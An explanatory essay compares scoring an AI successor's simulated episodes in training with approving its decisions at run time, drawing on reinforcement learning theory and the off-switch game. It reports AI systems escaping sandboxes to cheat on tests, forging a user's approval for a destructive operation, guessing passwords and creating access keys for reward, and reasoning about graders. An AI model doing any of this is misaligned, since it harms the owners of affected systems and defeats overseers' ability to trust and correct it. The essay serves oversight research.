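# Supervising an AI Successor: Reward During Training Compared with Permission at Run Time

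## The two forms of oversight and how they differ

Oversight of a new AI system takes two main forms. A supervisor can score the system's behaviour in simulations while developers train it, and then leave it to work alone. Or the supervisor can stay and review the system's decisions as it makes them, sometimes holding one back until someone approves it. The supervisor may be a person, a team or an AI system. The supervised system is called the successor because it usually replaces an older, less capable one. AI systems already act as supervisors. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models AI companies use in-house increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. A successor may be more knowledgeable and skilled than its supervisor, and the size of that difference is called the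 capability gap.

### What training and reward do

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour through training rather than from rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. A network of simple connected units processes data in layers, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it broad knowledge, and then train it further for a particular use.

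Reinforcement learning belongs to that later training. The system acts, each action receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. A reward works more like an instruction to the training algorithm about which way to change the weights than like a payment, despite what the word suggests. It can come from a person's preference or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. It can also come from a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the supervisor's scores and can then score far more behaviour than the supervisor could read.

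Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) give a small commercial example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In outline, the model received a positive reward when the programmer accepted a suggestion, a negative reward when the programmer rejected one, and zero when it made no suggestion. Nobody wrote a rule for when to withhold a suggestion. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

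A system's weights usually stop changing at deployment, when it starts real work. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix". They trace it from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most large language models follow it too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives a technical reason for the pattern: training a model on new tasks often damages its skill at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A fixed system still reads and responds to new messages, files and error reports, but the weights that produce its responses don't change.

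### One successor under each form

A hypothetical company wants a successor to run its computer systems, which includes restarting servers, installing updates, giving staff access to files and deleting data that nobody needs. The successor will make 100,000 decisions a day.

Under training supervision, engineers build a copy of the company's network and add staged employees, faults and intruders. The successor runs in this copy from a set starting point to a set end, and the supervisor then reviews the whole run and scores it. Each run is called a simulated life, or an episode in reinforcement learning. In one life the successor might replace a failing disk without trouble. In another it might end an outage by switching off the security software. The supervisor scores the first life high and the second low, and the training algorithm adjusts the successor's weights accordingly. After 20,000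 lives, the engineers fix the weights and connect the successor to the real network, and the supervisor leaves. On its first day the successor makes 100,000 decisions, five for every life the supervisor scored, and nobody reviews any of them.

Under run-time supervision, the successor starts work on the real network after its ordinary training, without a supervisor first watching it through 20,000 simulated lives. It carries out most of its decisions without asking. A rule picks out some that must wait, such as any deletion of customer data. The successor sends each of these to the supervisor as a referral and acts only if the answer is yes. If the rule catches one decision in a hundred, the supervisor gets 1,000 referrals a day. The supervisor can also look at actions afterwards and order the successor to reverse a bad one. This can fix a wrong setting but not an irreversible action, one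 whose harm no later correction can undo, such as erasing the only copy of a database.

Suppose the successor finds a disk nearly full and chooses to delete an old backup that holds the only copy of last year's invoices. Under training supervision, what it does next depends on what it learned from its simulated lives. It may check for a second copy first if enough of them punished careless deletions, but if none did, it will delete the invoices before anyone hears about it. Under run-time supervision, the successor refers the deletion to a supervisor, who will refuse it if they know about the invoices but may approve it if they don't. A refusal saves the backup but doesn't change the successor, so it may pick the same backup again next month.

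In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide supervision differently, into control and oversight. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight mostly reviews what has happened so that people can detect and repair failures, and it also includes policy and management. They class training a model with human feedback as control. Approving a deletion in advance would also be control, while reviewing yesterday's log would be oversight. Their division therefore splits run-time supervision between the two categories and puts training in the same category as permission. They add that built-in control can be harder to guarantee than a person's approval of each output, though such approval may be impossible if the system is fast or the budget is small.

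### Four differences inside one contrast

The example makes the two forms look like simple opposites, but they differ in four separate ways.

| Difference | Training supervision | Run-time supervision |
|---|---|---|
| When the supervisor judges | Before deployment | During deployment |
| What the supervisor judges | A whole simulated life | One decision |
| What the judgement does | Changes the successor | Stops or reverses one act |
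| Where the behaviour happens | In a simulated setting | In the real world |

A system can combine entries from both columns of the table. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one such mixture, which Cursor had in commercial use by March 2026. Composer is a model that edits code on a programmer's instructions. Cursor trains it in simulated coding environments, as most developers do, but also collects users' reactions to the released model's edits, turns them into rewards and uses these to update the weights. The company then tests the new version for regressions and releases it, repeating the cycle as often as every five hours. Users give these judgements during deployment, about real work, and mostly about single edits, so the system matches run-time supervision on three rows of the table. On the remaining row it is training, because a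 user's negative reaction changes the model but does not stop the edit that caused it.

Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement) to work for hours before reporting back. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would cover a complete outcome, much as the score for a simulated life does.

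The same article shows why the setting needs its own row. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The company's engineers could copy its servers almost exactly and still fail to simulate an accountant who keeps the only copy of the invoices in a folder called "old". Any difference between the situations in training and those at work is a distribution shift, and a supervisor who judges only simulated lives never sees how the successor behaves after the shift.

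The two forms can also mix in the other direction, when a judgement made during training, long before deployment, stops an act as a refusal does at run time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that watch the company's stronger models during reinforcement learning whenever the models can use software tools. Each detector is a monitor, a person or program that looks for bad behaviour without its findings serving as reward. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

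### Christiano's simulated human

A thought experiment by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the difference between scoring a system and using it easier to see. Arbital's *Modeling AI control with humans* sets it out. Imagine a computer simulation of an ordinary person in a world much like this one, with an unusual goal: the person wants high scores. An operator can send messages into the simulation and read the replies. The operator can also give a score at any time, save a snapshot of the simulation, stop it, and restart it from any snapshot. The person tries to maximise

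E[next score | a score comes next],

which is the expected value of the next score on the assumption that one is coming. The condition after the bar matters. It gives the person no reason to care how likely a score is, only how high it will be if it arrives.

Familiar kinds of machine learning correspond to different uses of these controls. In training supervision, the operator scores the person on a series of tasks, takes a snapshot and uses that frozen copy from then on. If the operator keeps scoring instead of using the snapshot, the process is what Christiano calls online learning. It is continued training when the scores are for real decisions in deployment. The operator can also use the controls to train the person through a simulated life. The person sees rewards along the way as ordinary information, and at the end the operator gives a single score, which is the average of those rewards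 with later ones weighted less. For the company's successor, this would happen 20,000 times before the snapshot was deployed.

Permission is easy to add to the model and involves no score. The operator reads the message "delete the backup", declines to act on it, and leaves the snapshot unchanged. The person learns nothing from the refusal and would ask for the same deletion if restarted from the same snapshot in the same situation.

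Christiano asked how close an operator with score-seeking simulated people could get to a better arrangement, in which the people are identical except that they want to help. He would be happy if the score-seekers took 10% longer than the helpers over the same tasks, or even three times as long. A method that took a thousand times as long would interest him but not make him happy. Supervision is difficult because a score-seeker and a helper can behave identically as long as good work earns the score.

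Christiano also considers a worse case, in which two people live in the simulation. Each message goes to one of them at random, and the odds gradually shift towards whichever has scored better. One wants the score, while the other, the "evil twin", wants influence over the outside world and earns good scores to stay in use. The operator cannot tell from good scores which of them is answering, and a snapshot preserves whichever one is ahead. Christiano did not think this particular scenario likely, but he still wanted methods that could withstand it, because a method that could not would probably have other serious faults.

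The model is simplified in important ways. It assumes that the learner wants high scores, but real training only makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, which does not settle whether the finished system wants high scores. Christiano himself warns that a real AI system may be much worse than a person at some things, perhaps including understanding people, and vastly better at others. A supervisor who can guess what a score-seeking human would try has less basis for predicting what such a system would try.

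### Where training and deployment run together

One objection to this contrast is that actual development often lacks a clean boundary between training and work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating the system after release, and notes that they often overlap. Developers also update deployed models with further training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places "internal deployment" between research and public release, with its own testing and close monitoring. At that stage, the company's staff already use a model that is still in development for the public.

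Some researchers would like to remove the boundary between training and deployment. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment and its surroundings are too complex for any finite training to cover. They accept that periodic retraining is already a form of ongoing learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens and would rather the system decided.

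Mistakes in a simulated setting can also have consequences outside it. In July 2026, Transformer reported, OpenAI models cheated on a test of hacking skill by escaping their isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI tools and held the answers. Two months later, an agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its most advanced training. It restarted on October 1 without the live internet, giving agents an "offline world" of stored web pages to browse instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

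The objection holds for three rows of the table, where the two forms of oversight differ in degree. A judgement can come early or late in a process with no fixed end. It can cover one edit, an afternoon's work or a whole project. The setting can be partly staged, as when an agent browses stored copies of real pages.

The judgement's effect on the successor is a much more reliable difference. A reward changes the successor's weights, and so its later decisions, but cannot undo the act that earned it. A refusal prevents one act without changing the weights. This is true in both staged and real networks, before and after release. A supervisor could later turn a refusal into a reward, but stopping the act and changing the weights would still be separate steps.

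Even this distinction is not sharp. After refusing permission to delete the invoices, the supervisor might add a standing instruction to check for a second copy before deleting any backup. The successor would then behave differently with the same weights. Behdin and colleagues accept that information in a model's context, the text it works from, can in principle count as a kind of learning, but they leave open how far such learning can go. An instruction is still easier to undo than a reward. Removing it ends its influence on later decisions made without it in context, while undoing a reward means returning to an earlier copy of the weights or training again.

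## The case for judging training and then stepping away

People who favour training supervision argue that a supervisor judges best after the work is finished, when it can read the whole record and nothing real is at stake. If it judges well, the successor's weights already contain what it had to teach. They argue that keeping the supervisor on afterwards slows the successor down and gives it an opportunity to mislead the supervisor.

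The first part of this argument goes back to a DeepMind research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Leike and colleagues proposed having people teach a reward model what to achieve and using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. For example, a finance director who can't repair a mail server can still tell whether the mail works. Leike and colleagues also wanted evidence about the finished system, for instance from testing and from study of its internal workings, because they did not think good training was enough to justify trust.

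### From scores to weights

For the company's successor, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Engineers run the successor through a batch of simulated lives, each with a prepared problem such as a failed disk or a stolen password.
2. The supervisor reads each life to its end and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. Engineers train a reward model on those scores.
4. The training algorithm changes the successor's weights to make high-scoring lives more likely.
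5. The changed successor goes through a new batch. The supervisor scores some of these lives too, and engineers use the scores to correct the reward model.
6. After enough rounds, the engineers fix the weights and connect the successor to the real network.

The reward model might learn from 20,000 scored lives and then score another two million, but the supervisor has to keep correcting it throughout training. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agent had learned to exploit the model's errors.

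Training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(life)]

Here θ is the successor's weights, and R(life) is the score of one complete life. E is the average over every life a successor with those weights might lead, counting each in proportion to its probability. So J is the successor's expected score.

Nobody can compute that average directly, because it covers far too many possible lives. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a course on reinforcement learning, derives a way round the problem. The probability of a life is the product of the probabilities of every decision the successor makes and every response from its surroundings. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the surroundings don't depend on the weights θ, so they drop out when the engineers calculate how the sum changes with θ. The engineers therefore need only sample lives and no formula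 for how the network behaves.

*Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the resulting estimate. With a baseline and a step size added, the update is:

θ(new) = θ + α × (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ (Rᵢ − b) × ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

N is the number of lives in the batch, i indexes the lives, and t indexes the decisions within a life. At decision t of life i, the successor has the information sᵢₜ and takes the action aᵢₜ. The policy, π, gives the probability of that action under the current weights, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Rᵢ is the life's score, b is the baseline, often an average score, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The two sums cover every decision in every life. The update makes every action in a life more likely if the life scored above the baseline, so that Rᵢ − b is positive, and less likely if it scored below.

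### One score for a thousand decisions

Many developers use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which runs the system several times on the same task and compares each run with the others. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a form in which each run gets a single reward of 0 or 1.

Suppose the successor faces the same outage eight times, makes 1,000 decisions each time, and restores the network in two of the eight attempts. The two successes score 1, the six failures score 0, and the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives every decision in a successful attempt a weight of +0.75 and every decision in a failed attempt a weight of −0.25. A pointless restart in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the repair that ended the outage.

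The useful decisions stand out only when the pushes add up across lives. If the successor checked for a second copy before deleting anything in both successful lives and in two failed ones, checking gets 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1. If it restarted the printers in one successful life and three failed ones, restarting gets 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. But eight lives are very few. If it had restarted the printers in just one life, and that life was successful, restarting would have gained 0.75 without contributing to the success, and only more lives could correct the error.

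The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome. Leike and colleagues counted it as an advantage of reward modelling that the learning algorithm, rather than the supervisor, has to solve this problem. The supervisor only needs to know the outcome, such as whether a failed network is working again.

The drawback is that the supervisor's scores carry very little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that this kind of training yields about one bit per episode, however long the episode is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received roughly 5.3 million bits. By that estimate, the supervisor's own scores give the company's successor 20,000 bits to guide 20 million decisions. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the question of why such training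 works at all. One common argument is that it can only bring out behaviour the model already had from its earlier training. If that is even partly right, the supervisor's scores reinforce some existing habits more than they create new ones, and the successor's conduct in unusual situations depends heavily on training that the supervisor never judged.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, each with an action and a response. One group of software-repair agents averaged about 64 turns. A wrong action at turn 3 can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it, and *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that GRPO does not distinguish the wrong action from the correct ones. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had found 56 methods for dividing the credit better. *Hindsight Credit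 Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, estimates after a success how necessary each action was. A supervisor could also score individual steps, but would then have to know which steps were good.

### What the supervisor gains

A learner has to make mistakes, and they do the least harm in a simulation. *Trial without Error* (2017) gives the example of a car that learns on real roads. It may drive slowly at first, but it must never hit a pedestrian, even at the start. In a simulation, the engineers can restart the program after a crash. Similarly, the company's successor can wipe the copy of the payroll database forty times while learning not to wipe the real one.

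This holds only if the model cannot escape the simulation. OpenAI's models have escaped from a test environment, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to upgraded environments. Connecting the copied network to real outside services would make the simulated lives more realistic, but each connection would also give the model a possible way out.

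A second advantage is that the supervisor sees the outcome before judging. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. A supervisor asked to approve the move in advance might well have refused, but one who scores finished games doesn't need to understand it. Similarly, the successor might end an outage by restarting servers in an order that the manual forbids, and earn a high score for it.

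But a simulated life has to last until the consequences of the successor's actions appear. If the successor deletes last year's invoices, nobody may notice until the auditors ask for them in spring, and a life that ends the same evening will score well. Judging by outcomes also rewards luck. A successor that deletes without checking scores as well as a careful one whenever a second copy happens to exist. Engineers can deal with luck by running the same scene with and without the second copy, so that carelessness scores worse on average. Slow consequences are harder to deal with, because engineers must anticipate them to build them into the simulation.

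The supervisor can also take a week over a difficult life, ask two colleagues for their opinions, and run the life again from the middle. Zhang shows that if engineers restore exactly the same situation, try two different actions, and let everything afterwards follow the same rules, the average difference in score is an unbiased measure of how much better one action was than the other. Reading the log cannot replace this test. Suppose the successor deletes a backup in half of its lives and keeps it in the other half, its choice depends on a fact the log omits, and every life ends well. The same log could come from a world where deleting is better on average or from one where it is worse. Zhang proves that no method using only the recorded text, actions and outcomes can tell two such worlds apart. An operator of a live network can rarely restore the exact situation, but engineers can do so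 much more easily in a simulation, provided they save the hidden state as well as the visible text.

Once deployed, the successor doesn't have to wait for anyone's permission. At 100,000 decisions a day, it makes more than one a second. If an intruder starts copying files at three in the morning, the successor can cut the connection at once. But it acts just as quickly when it is wrong. A bad habit that affects one decision in a thousand would produce 100 bad decisions a day, with nobody there to stop them.

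The last advantage is that the deployed successor can't flatter, rush or lie to a supervisor who has left. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case during internal use in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Avoiding manipulation is the weakest of the five advantages, because a successor without a supervisor would have no reason to forge approval only in the sense that it could carry out the destructive operation without any.

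### What low regret promises

Reinforcement learning has a body of theory behind it, and Christiano asks how much safety the theory can buy. In *Problem* he supposes that someone has a good algorithm for learning from scored episodes, and asks whether anyone could use it to build an AI that is both safe and useful. His measure of a good algorithm is its regret:

regret = Σₖ R(X, k) − Σₖ R(A, k)

Here k numbers the episodes, A is the learning algorithm, and X is a fixed policy for comparison, such as the way one particular human administrator would handle every episode. Regret is the total score the learner loses by not following X from the start. Christiano calls A competitive with X if the regret is small for every sequence of episodes. This is a strong requirement because the episodes need not resemble one another. He also considers a stronger requirement, that A compete with any simple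 improvement to itself that a person could describe and implement.

Suppose the administrator would have earned 18,000 points over the 20,000 simulated lives, and the successor earned 17,800. The regret is 200 points, or 0.01 per life. The successor could have produced that same regret by being slightly slower than the administrator in every life, or by matching the administrator in 19,800 lives and wiping the database in the other 200. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that the successor avoids rare disasters, unless the score punishes them much more heavily than it rewards ordinary work.

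The promise is also about scores, and a system can score well without behaving well. Christiano thought a capable learner could become very effective at gaining resources and influence, and that nobody knew how to build an equally effective learner that would use them as its owners would like.

Finally, the promise covers only the episodes the learner meets while it is still learning from their scores, and that learning ends when the weights are fixed. If real days at the company came from the same source as the simulated lives, a copy of the successor taken at a random point in training would still do nearly as well on average. But the real network may differ from the simulation, and the successor may behave differently if it can tell them apart. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest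 models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested than its other recent models do, which the company says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Christiano's version also assumes that the learner maximises its score in each episode separately, an assumption he calls apparently optimistic. In training, engineers can encourage this by resetting everything between episodes. The company's real network never resets, so a change the successor makes on Monday is still there on Friday. Christiano nevertheless thought the episodic case was the right one to study, because any algorithm that performs well across many real environments could probably do episodic learning too.

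### When the score rewards the wrong thing

A successor is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Leike and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In reward gaming, the successor exploits a badly chosen score. If the company's supervisor rewards only uptime, for instance, the successor may switch off security updates because they require restarts. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring process itself, perhaps by editing the log that the supervisor reads.

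Anthropic describes a case of gaming that could easily arise in the company's simulation. Some of its training environments showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. The model could earn the reward by guessing common passwords, and in more extreme cases it created new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic then built a test from environments without this flaw. All its production models tried to guess passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in around 20% of runs. Staff audited all the computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it.

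The case supports both sides. Because the behaviour appeared in training, Anthropic's staff could find the faulty environments and remove them from future runs without waiting for a customer to report the problem. But they had checked those environments before use and missed the flaws, partly because they tested them with older, less capable models that could not find the hacks. A more capable successor will tend to find faults in the score that its predecessors missed. A successor that had learned to guess passwords would do so on the company's real servers after the supervisor had gone.

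Rewarded cheating was rare in Anthropic's coding environments. An automated classifier found it in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes there, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were much more common, occurring in roughly 20% of episodes on a shared set of environments. At those rates, the company's 20,000 lives would contain about 4,000 attempts to cheat, of which about 12 would earn a reward. Most attempts would go unrewarded, which is encouraging, but rewarding the other 12 would still make cheating more likely.

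Models also reason about how they will be scored. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most of its long coding episodes, although the instructions had not mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't think that most of these cases led to cheating. In environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate of such references was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness of a grader more worrying in those environments because it could undermine the company's oversight.

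### How developers use this form

Leading developers use scored training to shape their models, but they don't step away afterwards. In the later stages of training, Anthropic aims to instill the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Paid workers choose between responses, and the model also undergoes reinforcement learning in simulated computer environments. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in Anthropic's training summary for the next version, released in November 2026.

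In some training, an automatic check replaces the supervisor's score. Zhang describes how DeepSeek trained R1, published in 2025, by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, without a reward model. The supervisor's judgement then goes into writing the check. Such a check works well for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but less well for deciding whether a backup is safe to delete.

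Anthropic also judges simulated behaviour without using the judgement as a reward. For each model, it runs about 4,100 sessions in which an AI investigator invents a situation and can rewind or restart the conversation. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on several dozen measures. Anthropic tries to keep these tests different from its training, because a model that had practised on them could pass without behaving well elsewhere. It says the tests may miss problems in very long runs.

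OpenAI met that problem in practice. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed there in ways the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's training. Before restoring limited access, it also added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control over the model while it worked.

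## The case for supervising decisions as they are made

Supporters of run-time supervision expect failures like those of OpenAI's long-running model, which appeared only once staff began using it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that sufficiently general systems will inevitably meet new situations in the real world, however carefully developers train them. Systems often behave unpredictably in these situations, and some of the resulting harm is irreparable. They want every high-stakes system to have a designated supervisor it can ask for help, such as a driver who can take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

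Part of the case for supervising at run time is that the supervisor can examine situations that engineers would otherwise have to foresee when they build simulated lives for training. If the successor proposes to delete an accountant's folder called "old", the supervisor can open the folder and look before deciding.

### Feedback, permission and the choice of what to refer

Feedback after an action causes no delay, and the supervisor can see what the action did. It works well if someone can still undo any harm. Permission comes before the action, so it can also prevent harm that nobody could undo. But the successor has to wait, and the supervisor has to judge the action without knowing what its results will be.

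No supervisor could approve 100,000 decisions a day, so something has to select the few that wait for approval. The simplest way is a fixed rule, such as "hold every deletion". A rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on the successor's cooperation, but it covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. If the successor shortens how long the backup software keeps old files, the software will delete the invoices next week, but the rule won't apply because the successor only changed a setting.

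A separate filter is more flexible. A second program, often another AI model, reads each proposed decision and holds those that look risky. It might recognise that the new setting amounts to a deletion. However, it may lack information that the successor has. Its operators must also choose between a strict threshold, which refers many harmless decisions to the supervisor, and a loose one, which lets more bad decisions through.

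The successor can also decide for itself when to ask for permission. It may have better information than any filter about what it is about to do and how uncertain it is, but this only helps if it has a reason to ask.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines that reason through a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

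Suppose the company's successor is considering a deletion that would free badly needed space. It thinks the deletion is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, because the folder may contain something important. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

A perfect supervisor would approve the deletion in the good case and refuse it in the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A supervisor who errs one time in five would approve a good deletion with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Asking is then worth

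0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

Asking a fallible supervisor is still the successor's best choice here, and would remain so until the supervisor erred more than three times in seven.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The second term is the best the robot can do without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is perfectly rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Such a human refuses only harmful actions, so a robot that wants what the human wants loses nothing by accepting a refusal.

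The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table shows the same calculation for a successor that assigns a probability of 0.95 to the deletion being good.

| Chance that the deletion is good | Act at once | Do nothing | Ask a perfect supervisor | Ask one who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The confident successor does better by acting at once than by asking the fallible supervisor. Even with a perfect supervisor, it gains only 1 by asking, so it would also act alone if the delay lost it more than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

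They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the human's probability of approving an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

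This is a problem for anyone supervising a more capable successor. As the successor learns more, it will often be surer of its own judgement and have better reason to doubt the supervisor's. Designers could make it less sure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

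The game also covers only a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the robot in the game already aims at the human's benefit, which training may fail to produce.

### When the supervisor lacks the facts

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that even a perfectly rational human may not be worth asking every time.

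In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code it has. The person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

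If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. So a referral should include the facts that the decision depends on. "May I delete this backup?" is a poor question if the successor has found invoices in the backup and the supervisor doesn't know about them. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. Partial improvements are less reliable, because giving the human more information, or allowing a limited message between the two, sometimes means that the AI asks less often under the best policy. All these results assume that asking carries no penalty.

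### Acting on predicted approval

For every choice, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly the supervisor would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It can work quickly because it usually predicts the supervisor's rating instead of waiting for it, and it can ask the supervisor when the prediction is uncertain.

The supervisor of such an agent only has to judge particular actions, not write down a complete goal. Mistakes should also be less serious. Careless ratings produce a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may have reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to both itself and the supervisor, which could rule out surprises such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Some proposals therefore use copies of the agent to strengthen the supervisor.

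The rating scale can determine whether the successor takes a dangerous risk. Suppose the successor is 99% sure that a second copy of a backup exists, and believes the supervisor knows for certain whether it does. If the supervisor always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, deleting the backup has an expected rating of 0.99 and keeping it has an expected rating of 0.01. The successor therefore deletes it, even if a mistake would ruin the company. If the supervisor would instead give −1,000 for destroying an only copy, deleting has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the successor keeps the backup or asks.

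### Theorems about asking for help

A successor that makes millions of decisions needs to ask its supervisor less often as it learns. Several theorems give conditions under which a system can do this and still avoid disaster.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with the problem of traps, which are states that destroy long-term value and allow no recovery. For example, in one possible world, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. A system that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out by experiment, and no algorithm does well in both. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the system starts afresh after each episode. Kosoy instead lets the system hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while it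 watches.

The system starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap. Otherwise the system delegates the choice to the adviser. It updates the probabilities from what it observes and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

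Kosoy's adviser must always avoid traps and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability. With such an adviser, the number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system effectively counts rewards. Total regret against the best possible policy grows at most as the horizon to the power of three quarters. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the system delegates about 10 times as often and the bound on its total regret grows 1,000-fold, so the bound per decision falls to a tenth. The system can eventually outperform its adviser. However, the bounds on delegations and regret also grow with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

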